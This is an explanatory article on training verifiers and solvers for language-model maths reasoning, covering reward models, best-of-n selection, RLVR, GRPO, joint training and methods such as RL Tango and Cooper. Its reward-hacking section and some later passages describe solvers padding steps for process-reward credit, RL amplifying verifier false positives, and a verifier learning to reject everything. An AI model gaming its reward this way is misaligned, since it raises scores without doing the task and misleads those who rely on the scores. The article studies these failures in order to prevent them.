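# Training verifiers and solvers for language model reasoning: separate reward models and joint optimisation

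## Solvers, verifiers and the signals that train them

A language model solving a mathematics problem writes out its reasoning step by step and ends with an answer. A model in this role is called a solver (papers also say generator, policy, reasoner or prover). A verifier is a learned model that reads the solver's work and scores it, usually with a number between 0 and 1. It can be a separate model or the solver itself under a different prompt. An answer key is a means of checking correctness outside the solver and verifier, such as a reference answer, unit tests for a program, or a proof checker.

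Most early work trained the verifier once, on solutions marked by people or against an answer key, and then used it unchanged. More recent work often trains the solver and verifier in the same run, either because a changing solver may need a verifier that changes with it or because one model might learn both jobs. These designs are all called joint training, but they differ considerably in how they can fail.

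### One problem, three solutions

A jacket costs $80. A shop raises the price by 25%, and a month later takes 25% off the new price. What does the jacket cost now?

A correct solution is "25% of 80 is 20, so the price goes up to $100; 25% of 100 is 25, so the discount brings it down to $75." The answer key contains only the number 75.

Here is a wrong solution that reads well: the price rises by a quarter and then falls by a quarter, so these equal and opposite changes cancel and the jacket costs $80 again. The only flaw is that the two quarters are taken from different amounts. A program that compares 80 with the correct answer, 75, rejects the solution at once. A verifier without the correct answer must find the flaw in the reasoning, and it may well miss it if tidy explanations mostly went with correct answers in its training data.

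A solution can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. Suppose the solver writes that the price rises to $100, that "25% off" means $25 off, and that the jacket therefore costs $75. The second step states a false rule that works only because the price happens to be $100, but the final answer still matches the answer key. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had human annotators look for such cases among grade-school word problems. When they trained a solver only on whether its final answers matched, 12.4% of its right-answer solutions contained at least one wrong step. When a verifier's scores guided the training instead, the figure was 5.5%. The annotators disagreed a lot (the 12.4% figure ranges from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether both or only one had to flag the error), so the gap is only suggestive.

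Comparing strings against an answer key can also reject correct answers, such as "120 minutes" when the reference answer is "2 hours", an example from *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025). *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) explores one solution across several subject areas, which is to give a verifier the reference answer and have it judge whether the solver's answer matches. The verifier can still be wrong, but comparing two answers is much easier than checking a chain of reasoning without a reference answer.

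### What a verifier scores

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Its training data is easy to produce by sampling many solutions from a solver and checking each final answer against the key. The model is then trained to predict the result of that check. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual loss for a single solution as −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], where r is the verifier's score and y is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. For the "changes cancel" solution, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.1. After training, the verifier can score problems that have no key. It also learns the key's mistakes, since the "$25 off" solution is labelled correct in the training data.

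A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the verifier's probabilities that each step was correct. If the three steps of the "changes cancel" argument scored 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10 (invented figures), the solution would score about 0.09, and the 0.10 would show that it went wrong at the third step.

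Human step labels are expensive, so many later projects generate them automatically. In the common method, described by V and colleagues, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step is labelled correct if some of those attempts reach the right answer. Liu and colleagues distinguish correctness, whether a step is true, from value, whether it tends to lead to the right answer. The automatic labels measure value. For example, the step "25% off means $25 off" is false, but it can have high value in a problem where the original price is $100.

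A generative verifier writes a critique before it gives its verdict. On the jacket problem, it might recompute 25% of 100, find that the result is 25 rather than 20, and reject the solution. According to Liu and colleagues, the model in *Generative Verifiers* (2024) reasons through the solution in text, and the score is the probability it then assigns to a word such as "Yes". A generative verifier can judge whole solutions or single steps. Writing a critique takes computing time for every solution checked, which adds up when a training run needs scores for millions of them.

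### Choosing among samples and rewarding the solver

The simpler way to use a verifier is best-of-n, which samples n solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method. Suppose four attempts at the jacket problem give 80, 80, 80 and 75, with scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A majority vote returns 80, while best-of-4 returns 75. Uesato and colleagues, who drew 96 samples per problem, used a compromise in which each solution's vote is weighted by its score; here 75 wins by 0.9 to 0.5. A good verifier can therefore pick out the correct answer even when the solver is usually wrong, provided that at least one sample is right.

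Best-of-n does not change the solver, but reinforcement learning trains it on the solutions it writes. Each solution receives a reward, which can come from a verifier or an answer key, and training makes the text of highly rewarded solutions more probable.

When the reward comes from an answer key, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training openly released language models, introduced the name. Its reward is 10 if a checking program finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the solver's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy of the model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. In the same report, adding a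 learned reward model's score to the answer-key reward made training noisier and gave worse results on GSM8K. This is only weak evidence against verifiers, because the reward model seems to have been a general one trained on preferences between responses, with no special skill at checking arithmetic.

(RLVR papers often call the checking program itself a "verifier". It is a fixed rule and learns nothing, so it belongs with the answer key.)

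The method for training the solver on its rewards is a separate choice. A common one is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, the solver writes a group of solutions, and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four solutions have rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two correct solutions and lowers it in the two wrong ones, with a cap on how much a single update can gain from changing any one token's probability. PPO, an older method, gets its baseline from a second large network that estimates how well the solver is likely to do. GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline instead, so it doesn't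 need that network.

If all four solutions fail, every reward equals the mean and the solver learns nothing from the problem. A learned verifier's finer scores would break the tie, which is a good reason to use one. But after dividing by the standard deviation, scores of 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 also normalise to +1, −1, −1 and +1. A difference of one hundredth, which is quite possibly noise, then affects the solver as much as the difference between a correct and an incorrect solution.

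GRPO and RLVR are often used together, but neither requires the other. *Tulu 3* ran RLVR with PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO on the scores of a learned reward model, sampling 64 solutions per problem.

### False positives and reward hacking

A false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. Lightman and colleagues instead use the term for a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning, which a check against the answer key wrongly accepts. Reward hacking is raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It can happen through false positives or through padding. Liu and colleagues cite solvers that added many true but unnecessary steps because the process reward model gave credit for each one, while their answers got no more accurate.

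Suppose a verifier accepts the "changes cancel" argument, and the solver writes that argument once in fifty attempts. In best-of-n, this occasionally leads to a wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, it can also make the solver use the argument more often. If the problem is hard, the other three solutions in the group may also be wrong, and the verifier may correctly reject them. The rewards are then 0, 0, 1, 0, and the false positive receives an advantage of +1.73, against −0.58 for each of the others. On an easy problem, correct solutions would also be rewarded, which would reduce the false positive's advantage. Training therefore reinforces the error most strongly when the solver produces no correct solutions, and after enough updates the rare argument can become the usual one. This can happen without the solver modelling the verifier or intending anything. A verifier's error rate before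 training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on the solutions it will see later.

This is the main argument for updating the verifier as the solver changes. Because the old reward model might no longer suffice for the new solver, *DeepSeekMath* tried a version of training that alternated between the two, adding fresh solutions from the current solver to the reward model's training data alongside 10% of older data. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had already compared retraining the verifier with keeping it fixed and found, somewhat to their surprise, no significant difference. Their comparison was preliminary and covered at most five rounds of training on grade-school problems, so it is limited evidence about long runs.

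### Three questions about a design

Three yes-or-no questions separate most of the designs:

1. Does the verifier change while the solver trains?
2. Do solver and verifier share weights, so that one model plays both roles?
3. Does the verifier's score enter the solver's reward?

That makes eight combinations, of which only six are possible. If the solver and verifier share weights, every update to the solver also changes the verifier, even when the verifying role isn't being trained, so the verifier can't stay fixed. Freezing a copy would keep it fixed, but the copy would then be a separate model.

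Four systems that Liu and colleagues survey train and use verifiers in different ways. V-STaR trains a verifier on a solver's correct and incorrect solutions, but uses only the answer key to select the solutions the solver learns from. PRIME updates a process reward model during training and adds its scores to the reward from the answer key. RL^V trains a single model to solve problems and judge solutions, and uses the judgements when answering questions after training. In self-rewarding language models, a model rates its own responses and then trains on those ratings.

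| Design | Verifier changes during solver training | Shared weights | Score enters solver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n in Lightman and colleagues | No (the solver is fixed too) | No | No |
| Fixed-verifier runs in Uesato and colleagues | No | No | Yes, by selecting the solutions to train on |
| V-STaR | Yes | No | No |
| PRIME; the alternating version of *DeepSeekMath* | Yes | No | Yes |
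| RL^V | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-rewarding language models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last four rows all count as joint training, but a result about one may not apply to the others. In V-STaR the solver gains nothing from a false positive during training, which removes the usual cause of reward hacking. A bad verifier mostly does harm after training, when it picks the wrong sample, and a larger n gives it more chances to find a wrong solution that it scores highly. In PRIME and *DeepSeekMath* the solver can gain from false positives, so both rely on updates to the verifier to correct each error before the solver exploits it much. If the updates come too slowly, the solver can exploit these errors much as it could with a fixed verifier.

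When a solver and verifier share weights, their errors tend to coincide. A model that treats equal percentage increases and decreases as cancelling out is likely both to use that argument in a solution and to score it as correct. In RL^V, this weakens the check but does not corrupt the solver's reward, which comes from outside the model. When the verifier's score is also part of the reward, an update meant to improve the solutions can make the grading more lenient too, and either change raises the reward.

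The severity of this problem depends heavily on how the verifier's training data is labelled. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward model's labels came from checking final answers, so a solution ending in $80 would be labelled wrong in the next round, even if the current reward model had scored it highly. A self-rewarding model without an answer key has no such correction and can keep giving the $80 answer a high score indefinitely.

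## The case for a separately trained verifier

A separately trained verifier learns from outside labels, usually from people or an answer key, and its weights are fixed before anyone relies on its scores. Training the solver further therefore cannot make the grading more lenient, although the solver may still learn to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. How well this works depends on what the verifier has learned, and methods for training verifiers have changed a good deal since 2021.

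### Learning from final answers

When Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier at OpenAI, even the largest GPT-3 models often failed at multi-step arithmetic. The team built GSM8K, with about 8,500 problems and written solutions, and then worked in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned a solver on the written solutions, passing over the training set twice.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from this solver and marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
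3. They trained the verifier on the marked solutions in a single pass.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" stopped training the solver after two passes over the data because further training made its samples too alike. The solver's single best guess kept improving, but it solved fewer problems at least once in 100 attempts, which left fewer correct solutions for a verifier to find. The paper also used separate networks so that the solver's training could end early.

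The verifier is a language model with one small addition. At every position in a text, a language model computes a score for each token that might come next. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one token for grading, then multiplied its score by one learned number and added another to predict whether the solution is right. This "scalar head" produces a prediction after every token of the solution. In training, every token has the same target, 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the "changes cancel" solution to the jacket problem, the target is 0 even at the opening words, which contain no error. The best possible prediction there is therefore how often solutions that begin this way turn out right.

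A verifier that graded only complete solutions learned faster at first but soon overfitted, while one that graded every token kept improving and performed better in the end. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that grading each token pushes the model to judge the reasoning rather than memorise final answers. However, the whole-solution verifier performed similarly once they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Token-by-token grading may therefore help mostly by reducing overfitting.

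The verifier's training had two losses. One was the squared error between its prediction and the correctness label, and the other was the ordinary language-modelling loss for predicting the next token of a written solution. Cobbe and colleagues added the two without weights and found that the sum worked better than the verification loss alone. They called it a "joint objective", which is easy to misread today. Both losses train the verifier, and the solver doesn't change at all. (They did remark that one model could in principle do both jobs, and cited concurrent work by Shen and colleagues that trained a model to generate and rank solutions.)

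On the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter solver, with a verifier of the same size choosing among 100 of its solutions, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter solver that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equated this gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. However, the small system writes and checks 100 solutions per problem while the large one writes only one, so it uses roughly seven times as much computation per problem. With small training sets, the verifier gave no benefit.

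Accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more samples per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall, probably because larger pools contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved accuracy. The best number of solutions to include was 3 to 5 out of 100 samples and about 30 out of 3,200.

A large solver with a small verifier also did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relies on coarse cues instead of checking the argument. But it can sometimes do more. In one hand-picked example, it gave a low score to a solution that had faulty reasoning but the right answer, which would have been labelled correct in training.

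### Labels for single steps

An outcome label gives only indirect evidence about where a solution went wrong. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that a learner can see every step but has no labels showing which steps are valid, so it can detect a bad step only through the step's effect on how often solutions succeed.

Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of a solution up to the first mistake. This gives more information than an overall label only when the solution is wrong, because it shows where the mistake is. To avoid spending the labellers' time on obvious mistakes, they mostly chose solutions that the current verifier scored highly despite a wrong final answer, so each contained at least one error the verifier had missed. In a smaller simulation, this made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

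"Let's Verify Step by Step" kept the solver fixed and tested verifiers on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The system solved 78.2% when a verifier trained on step labels chose the answer. A verifier trained on outcome labels did only slightly better than majority voting, and the gap between the two verifiers widened as the number of samples grew. Because the two had different training data, a second comparison used the large step verifier in place of human labellers to train smaller verifiers on identical solutions. Step labels gave better results at every data size. Outcome labels from the large verifier also worked noticeably better than labels from matching the final answer, which suggests that part of the outcome verifier's weakness came from training on solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

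*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labels with the repeated continuations described earlier. A second model finished the solution eight times from each step. The "soft" label for a step is the fraction of those continuations that reach the right answer, and the "hard" label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise. If one continuation in eight recomputes the price after the false claim "the two changes cancel" and arrives at $75, the soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is 1, the same as for a good step. A correct step on a very hard problem can get 0 under either rule because the second model can't finish from there. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because these fitted more easily into ordinary language-model training.

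The labels were useful despite the noise. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy when choosing among 256 solutions, first on GSM8K and then on the 500 MATH problems.

| Solver | Majority vote | Outcome verifier | Step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0 / 39.4 | 91.8 / 40.4 | 93.2 / 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | 82.6 / 44.2 | 90.0 / 43.7 | 90.9 / 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2 / 45.4 | 92.6 / 45.3 | 93.3 / 47.0 |

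On grade-school problems, training the verifier on step labels instead of outcome labels added about a point. On MATH it added between 1.7 and 4.1 points, and for two of the three solvers the verifier trained on outcome labels was no better than a majority vote.

Later projects have extended step verifiers to agents, whose actions can't be clearly judged right or wrong until the task ends, and have taken labels from formal verification tools. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which surveys this work, objects that a step verifier is still a learned model, so it is as easy to game and as hard to interpret as an outcome verifier. It proposes programmed checks on each step instead. The objection seems right, but such checks need steps with a declared format, which most reasoning in ordinary language lacks.

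### Teaching a verifier to explain the error

Generative verifiers pose a different training problem, because an answer key can show whether the verdict at the end of a critique is correct, but not whether the critique found the real flaw.

Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, rewarded only the final ratings and left the critique to improve as a means to them. Their Explanatory Verifier started as Qwen3-8B, an openly released 8-billion-parameter model, and they trained it with GRPO. It reads a question and two candidate solutions, writes out its reasoning, and rates each solution from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). The reward for a rating v depends on y, which is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not:

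p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v

reward = y log p̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂)

The total is the sum over the two solutions. For a correct solution, a rating of 10 earns −0.11, a 5 earns −0.69 and a 0 earns −2.30, so a confident mistake costs far more than an uncertain one. If 70% of the solutions that look a certain way are correct, the best rating for them is the one that makes p̂ equal 0.7, which is 7.5. The reward therefore favours honest uncertainty between 10% and 90%, and beyond those limits the best rating is simply 0 or 10. Garg and colleagues chose this formula because squared error often pushed ratings to the extremes. (Squared error also favours honest probabilities on average, so the difference presumably lay in how training went.)

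The maths data consisted of only 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 questions, including 294 pairs held out for validation. Garg and colleagues had removed proofs, multi-part questions and anything else that a program couldn't mark reliably. Before training, the model rated nearly everything highly. Afterwards it was better at picking the correct solution and at recognising when both were wrong. Majority voting can't recognise when both are wrong, because it counts two solutions with the same wrong answer as agreement. When the team added coding problems, the ratings bunched around 5, and the team had to allow longer critiques and drop the hardest problems.

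In use, the solver writes two solutions and writes more only if the verifier rejects both. This gave higher accuracy than majority voting when the limit on attempts was low and similar accuracy when it was high, with fewer tokens. Passing the critique back to a solver had mixed results on AIME, an American school competition. Accuracy on the 2025 problems rose from 0.65 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B but only from 0.67 to 0.68 for Qwen3-8B. On the 2024 problems, it fell from 0.77 to 0.76 for Qwen3-32B. With 30 problems a year, the smaller changes could easily be noise.

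A method from May 2026 trains the critique itself. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, started from the observation that a model which misses the flaw in a solution can often find it when the prompt includes a correct reference solution, because the task is then mostly comparison. Training goes as follows:

1. The solver attempts a training problem.
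2. The verifier reads the problem and the attempt, and writes a critique and a verdict.
3. A "teacher", which is the same verifier model with the reference solution in its prompt, supplies the probabilities it would assign to each token of that critique.
4. Training moves the verifier's probabilities towards the teacher's. A second term in the loss rewards verdicts that agree with the answer key.

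After training, the verifier works without the reference. Training it to imitate critiques written entirely by the teacher gave no gain. According to Wu and Raghunathan, this is because the verifier's own critiques soon depart from the teacher's wording, and it was never trained to continue from that point.

"Self-trained" refers to the teacher and the verifier, which are the same model given two different prompts. The solver starts from the same weights as the verifier, but Wu and Raghunathan then train the verifier as a separate copy, so the two no longer share weights. In some of their other runs, a single model checks its own work.

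In one test, the verifier criticised a solution and the solver revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On maths problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once but in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, this loop reached 27.4% accuracy with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. The larger Qwen3-32B, working alone, reached 17.8%. Training only on verdicts helped little, so the benefit seems to come from learning where errors lie. In another experiment, the answer key supplied the correct verdict and only the critiques varied. Critiques from the untrained verifier improved accuracy by 5.2 points over telling the solver only that its solution seemed wrong, and critiques from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

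### Reasons for keeping the verifier separate

The usual argument for a second model is that its errors are less correlated with the solver's. A separate verifier can learn to reject the "changes cancel" argument even while the solver keeps producing it. On the hardest science questions in Wu and Raghunathan's tests, a solver that checked its own work improved only from 1.5% to 2.1%, but with the trained verifier it reached 21.0%. This is good evidence for training the verifier, but weaker evidence for making it a separate model, because the self-checking model had not been trained to criticise.

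A separate verifier's errors are not independent of the solver's. Cobbe and colleagues got slightly better results when they initialised the verifier from the solver rather than from the original pretrained model, probably because the verifier was then better adapted to the solver's writing. It likely also inherits some of the solver's blind spots this way. Researchers could test this directly by training shared and separate verifiers on the same labels and counting how often each accepts its solver's errors.

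A fixed verifier also gives the solver a stable target. If the average score rises during training, the solver's output must have changed, and scores from different weeks are on the same scale. When both models are changing, a higher score may only mean that the verifier now scores the same work higher. Retraining the verifier can be unstable even when the solver doesn't change. Lightman and colleagues repeatedly retrained the small verifier that chose which solutions to label, but ran into an instability they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting verifiers were no better than before.

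A frozen verifier's errors never get corrected, so its stability is a weakness if the solver learns to exploit them. Wu and Raghunathan largely avoid this by keeping the verifier's verdict out of the reward. In their second training method, the solver writes a solution, a frozen verifier criticises it, the solver revises, and the reward depends only on the answer key. They applied this method to a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. Its accuracy on first attempts, with no verifier present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same amount of extra RLVR gave no gain.

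Much of that improvement didn't require a separate verifier, however. Averaged over the two problem sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% after training with the frozen verifier, and to 29.8% after training in which the solver criticised itself. The separate verifier had a clearer advantage after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with self-criticism.

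A more practical reason is that labels are expensive and a finished verifier can serve several solvers. In *Math-Shepherd*, one verifier per benchmark ranked solutions from three solvers, although it was trained on solutions from much smaller models. The paper also used a verifier built on Mistral-7B as the reward in reinforcement learning for two solvers. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% and LLaMA2-7B from 66.6% to 73.2%, in both cases more than with an outcome verifier. Garg and colleagues trained a verifier on solutions from Qwen3-8B and used it on Qwen3-32B, where it reached 77% on AIME 2025 with three quarters of the tokens that majority voting needed. The verifier can also be small. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained by Wu and Raghunathan's method scored 26.4%, against 27.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. In these cases the problems stayed much the same while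 the solver changed, and a general verifier may suit a highly specialised solver less well.

Finally, developers can test a finished verifier before using it. Lightman and colleagues tested theirs on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams released after the models' pretraining data was gathered. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the step verifier got 72.9% right, the outcome verifier 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome verifier beat majority voting overall only because of the AMC competition problems. It did worse in calculus, chemistry and physics, which anyone planning to use it in those subjects would want to know beforehand. In joint training, a test like this applies to only one checkpoint, and the next update may change the result. Even for a fixed verifier, the result holds only for solutions like those in the test.

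### Sound verifiers and weak solvers

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of what a learned verifier can guarantee. The verifier reads a problem, some reasoning that is correct so far, and one new step, and answers yes or no. It makes a soundness mistake when it accepts an incorrect step and a completeness mistake when it rejects a correct one. A sound verifier never accepts an incorrect step, though it may reject many correct ones. When the verifier has to locate the first error in a whole solution, placing it too late is a soundness mistake and placing it too early is a completeness mistake.

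A verifier does more harm by accepting incorrect steps than by rejecting correct ones. A solver that writes a correct next step with probability 0.3 may complete a correct ten-step solution only about 6 times in a million (0.3 to the tenth power). If a perfect verifier checks every step and the solver can retry a rejected step up to 24 times, the system completes a correct solution more than 99% of the time. If the verifier wrongly rejects a random 5% of correct steps, this success rate barely changes, because the solver tries again. But if it accepts a random 5% of incorrect steps, about a tenth of accepted steps are wrong, and roughly two thirds of the finished solutions contain an error.

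A sound verifier strengthens a weak solver by filtering its proposals, without changing the solver's weights. When the retries run out, the combined system answers "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues call a solver α-good on a problem if, after any correct beginning it has produced, its next step is correct with probability at least α. Their theorem bounds the chance of an incorrect solution by the verifier's soundness error, which is zero for a perfectly sound verifier. Completeness mistakes and problems on which the solver isn't α-good mostly lead to more abstentions. The result also covers a group of solvers, provided at least one of them is α-good at each step, so one verifier could combine a solver that is good at calculus with another that is good at induction.

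Learning to be perfectly sound, meaning never accepting an incorrect step, can take a very long time. Suppose one of a million candidate verifiers is perfect, and the learner discards every candidate that turns out to be wrong. If it follows the majority of the remaining candidates, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 19 mistakes. A learner that must be perfectly sound can accept a step only when all the remaining candidates accept it. Each mistake may then eliminate just one candidate, so in the worst case it wrongly rejects 999,999 steps.

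Allowing even a few soundness mistakes greatly reduces the bound on total mistakes. If k are allowed, the total is at most the largest m for which C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,k+1) ≤ n, where n is the number of candidates and C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For a million candidates and k = 1, the bound is 1,413. The exact figure depends on the particular set of candidates. Balcan and colleagues define the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, which equals the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner with a given k.

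How many extra mistakes a learner must make to be perfectly sound depends on the problem. If each candidate verifier rejects exactly one of n steps, a sound learner may wrongly reject n − 1 steps, but a learner allowed one soundness mistake can accept every step until it is wrong, which identifies the bad step. In a river-crossing puzzle with unknown rules, however, the learner can accept only moves it already has confirmation for, and perfect soundness requires no extra mistakes.

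To train the verifier, Balcan and colleagues run it with the solver on one set of problems while an expert corrects its mistakes, and they keep every version of the verifier. They then test these versions on new problems and choose one with low rates of both kinds of error. A small set of correct solutions to each problem can replace the expert if it includes every correct way of solving that problem.

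The theory also limits how far a verifier can be reused. After a step is wrongly rejected, a solver may make proposals it would never otherwise make, and a verifier trained only on exchanges between the solver and a perfect verifier has no examples of these. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which such training on m examples leaves either a constant rate of wrongly rejected steps or a soundness error of order d/m, where d measures the complexity of the set of candidate verifiers. Training on the verifier's own exchanges with the solver reduces the soundness error to about 1/m. So a verifier may need training with the particular solver it will check, even if that solver never changes.

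The guarantees require strong assumptions. The set of candidate verifiers must contain a perfect one, the expert must make no errors, and a step must count as correct only if it also makes progress towards a solution. The algorithms may also be too slow to run in practice. Most importantly for reinforcement learning, the guarantees no longer apply once training changes the solver's weights, although the solver can respond to the verifier's feedback within a problem.

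## The case for updating the verifier alongside the solver

A fixed verifier can become less reliable as the solver trains, because training tends to remove the mistakes the verifier catches and leave the ones it misses. One remedy is to keep training the verifier on the solver's current outputs.

Updating the verifier during training requires labels, and people can't mark steps quickly enough to supply them in the middle of a run. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling steps by repeated continuations takes about ten times as much sampling as writing whole solutions. But checking a final answer takes very little compute, and RLVR already does it for every solution. Four methods from 2025 use that check to update a separate verifier while the solver trains. They differ in what the verifier learns from the check and in how much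 of the solver's reward depends on the verifier.

### Step judgements from a whole-solution label

*RL Tango* (2025) pairs a solver with a generative verifier that analyses each step of a solution, marks it correct or incorrect, and then judges the whole solution. Training alternates between three solver updates with the verifier frozen and one verifier update with the solver frozen.

The solver's reward has two parts. The answer key gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The verifier gives 1/K for each step it marks correct and −1/K for each step it marks incorrect, where K is the number of steps in the solution. Dividing by K is meant to stop the number of steps from affecting the reward. The method normalises each part separately across the group of solutions, as in GRPO. A token's step advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps,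 and the two parts combine as

advantage = (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage.

Suppose a group contains just the correct jacket solution and the "changes cancel" solution, each with three steps, and the verifier marks every step correct except the last step of the wrong solution. Five of the six step rewards are 1/3 and the other is −1/3, which normalise to about 0.45 and −2.24. In the wrong solution, the step advantages are −1.34, −1.79 and −2.24, while the outcome advantage is −1 throughout. With α at 0.1, its starting value for GRPO, the totals are −1.03, −1.08 and −1.12. Training therefore discourages the faulty step only slightly more than the sound steps before it, and most of the signal comes from the answer key. α decays to 0.001 over the run to reduce the risk of reward hacking later in training.

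In *RL Tango*, the verifier earns a reward of 1 if its overall verdict agrees with the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. The reward doesn't depend on whether its judgements of individual steps are right. The paper attributes the verifier's growing skill at judging steps to the reasoning it writes before the verdict. A critique that finds the real error is more likely to end in the right verdict, so rewarding right verdicts also makes such critiques more common.

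This is plausible, but in one of the paper's examples the verifier reached the right verdict for partly wrong reasons. The problem was to count the integers n that make a logarithmic expression a real number. The verifier correctly rejected the solver's answer of 1,000, but it also marked counting n = 1 as an error. The correct count, 901, includes n = 1, yet the verifier received no penalty for this mistake.

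Even so, the step judgements improved. On ProcessBench, a set of competition-maths solutions with annotated errors, the trained verifier had an F1 score of 43.9, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose version of the model the verifier started from, scored 32.6, and the best process reward model of similar size in the comparison scored 42.1.

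The solver is mostly wrong at first, so a verifier trained this way can get a high reward by rejecting everything, and in early trials it quickly learned to do that. *RL Tango* therefore gives more weight to whichever kind of solution is rarer. If 10 solutions are correct and 90 are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one in the verifier's training. The verifier also trains alone for 40 steps before its judgements affect the solver's training.

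In the main experiments, the solver was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier was Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at maths but can read longer texts. They trained on a pool of 455,000 problems with answers. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five competition-maths benchmarks after 200 solver steps with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Answer key only | With *RL Tango*'s verifier |
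|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 | 46.1 |
| RLOO | 37.2 | 46.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.1 | 46.9 |

With GRPO, average accuracy on four benchmarks outside mathematics also rose, from 57.6% to 61.1%. Each score comes from a single attempt per problem, so some individual results are unreliable. Accuracy on AIME 2025 doubled from 10% to 20%, a difference of only three problems out of thirty. The similar gains with all three algorithms are more convincing. The solver also needed only 60 steps to match what GRPO reached in 200, although this count excludes the compute used to write critiques and train the verifier.

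### Pairing correct solutions with altered copies

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the verifier an easier task. The verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the solution, and produces one score for whether the solution is correct. This score is the solver's only reward for correctness.

Hong and colleagues measured how often a rule-based checker, Math-Verify, rejects correct answers by testing it on the maths part of VerifyBench, a benchmark for answer checking. Of the 360 solutions it accepted, 345 were correct, but the benchmark contained 549 correct solutions. Its acceptances are therefore reliable, though more than a quarter of the solutions it rejected were correct.

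The team first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier called VerifyRM on solutions from 11 language models. Math-Verify and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, both labelled the solutions, and the team kept the 58,700 on which they agreed. VerifyRM reached 89.4% accuracy on VerifyBench, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify. Each round of joint training then goes as follows:

1. The solver writes 16 solutions to each problem, VerifyRM scores them against the reference answer, and GRPO updates the solver.
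2. For each problem, the method picks at random one solution that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example.
3. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and tries again until Math-Verify rejects the result. This is the negative example.
4. VerifyRM trains to score the positive example above the negative one.

For the jacket problem, the positive example might be a solution ending in $75, and the negative example the same solution with an arithmetic slip that leads to $70. The loss for a pair is −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where s⁺ and s⁻ are the raw scores of the positive and negative examples and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.13 if the positive example scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. If the method can't build a valid pair for a problem, verifier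 training skips that problem.

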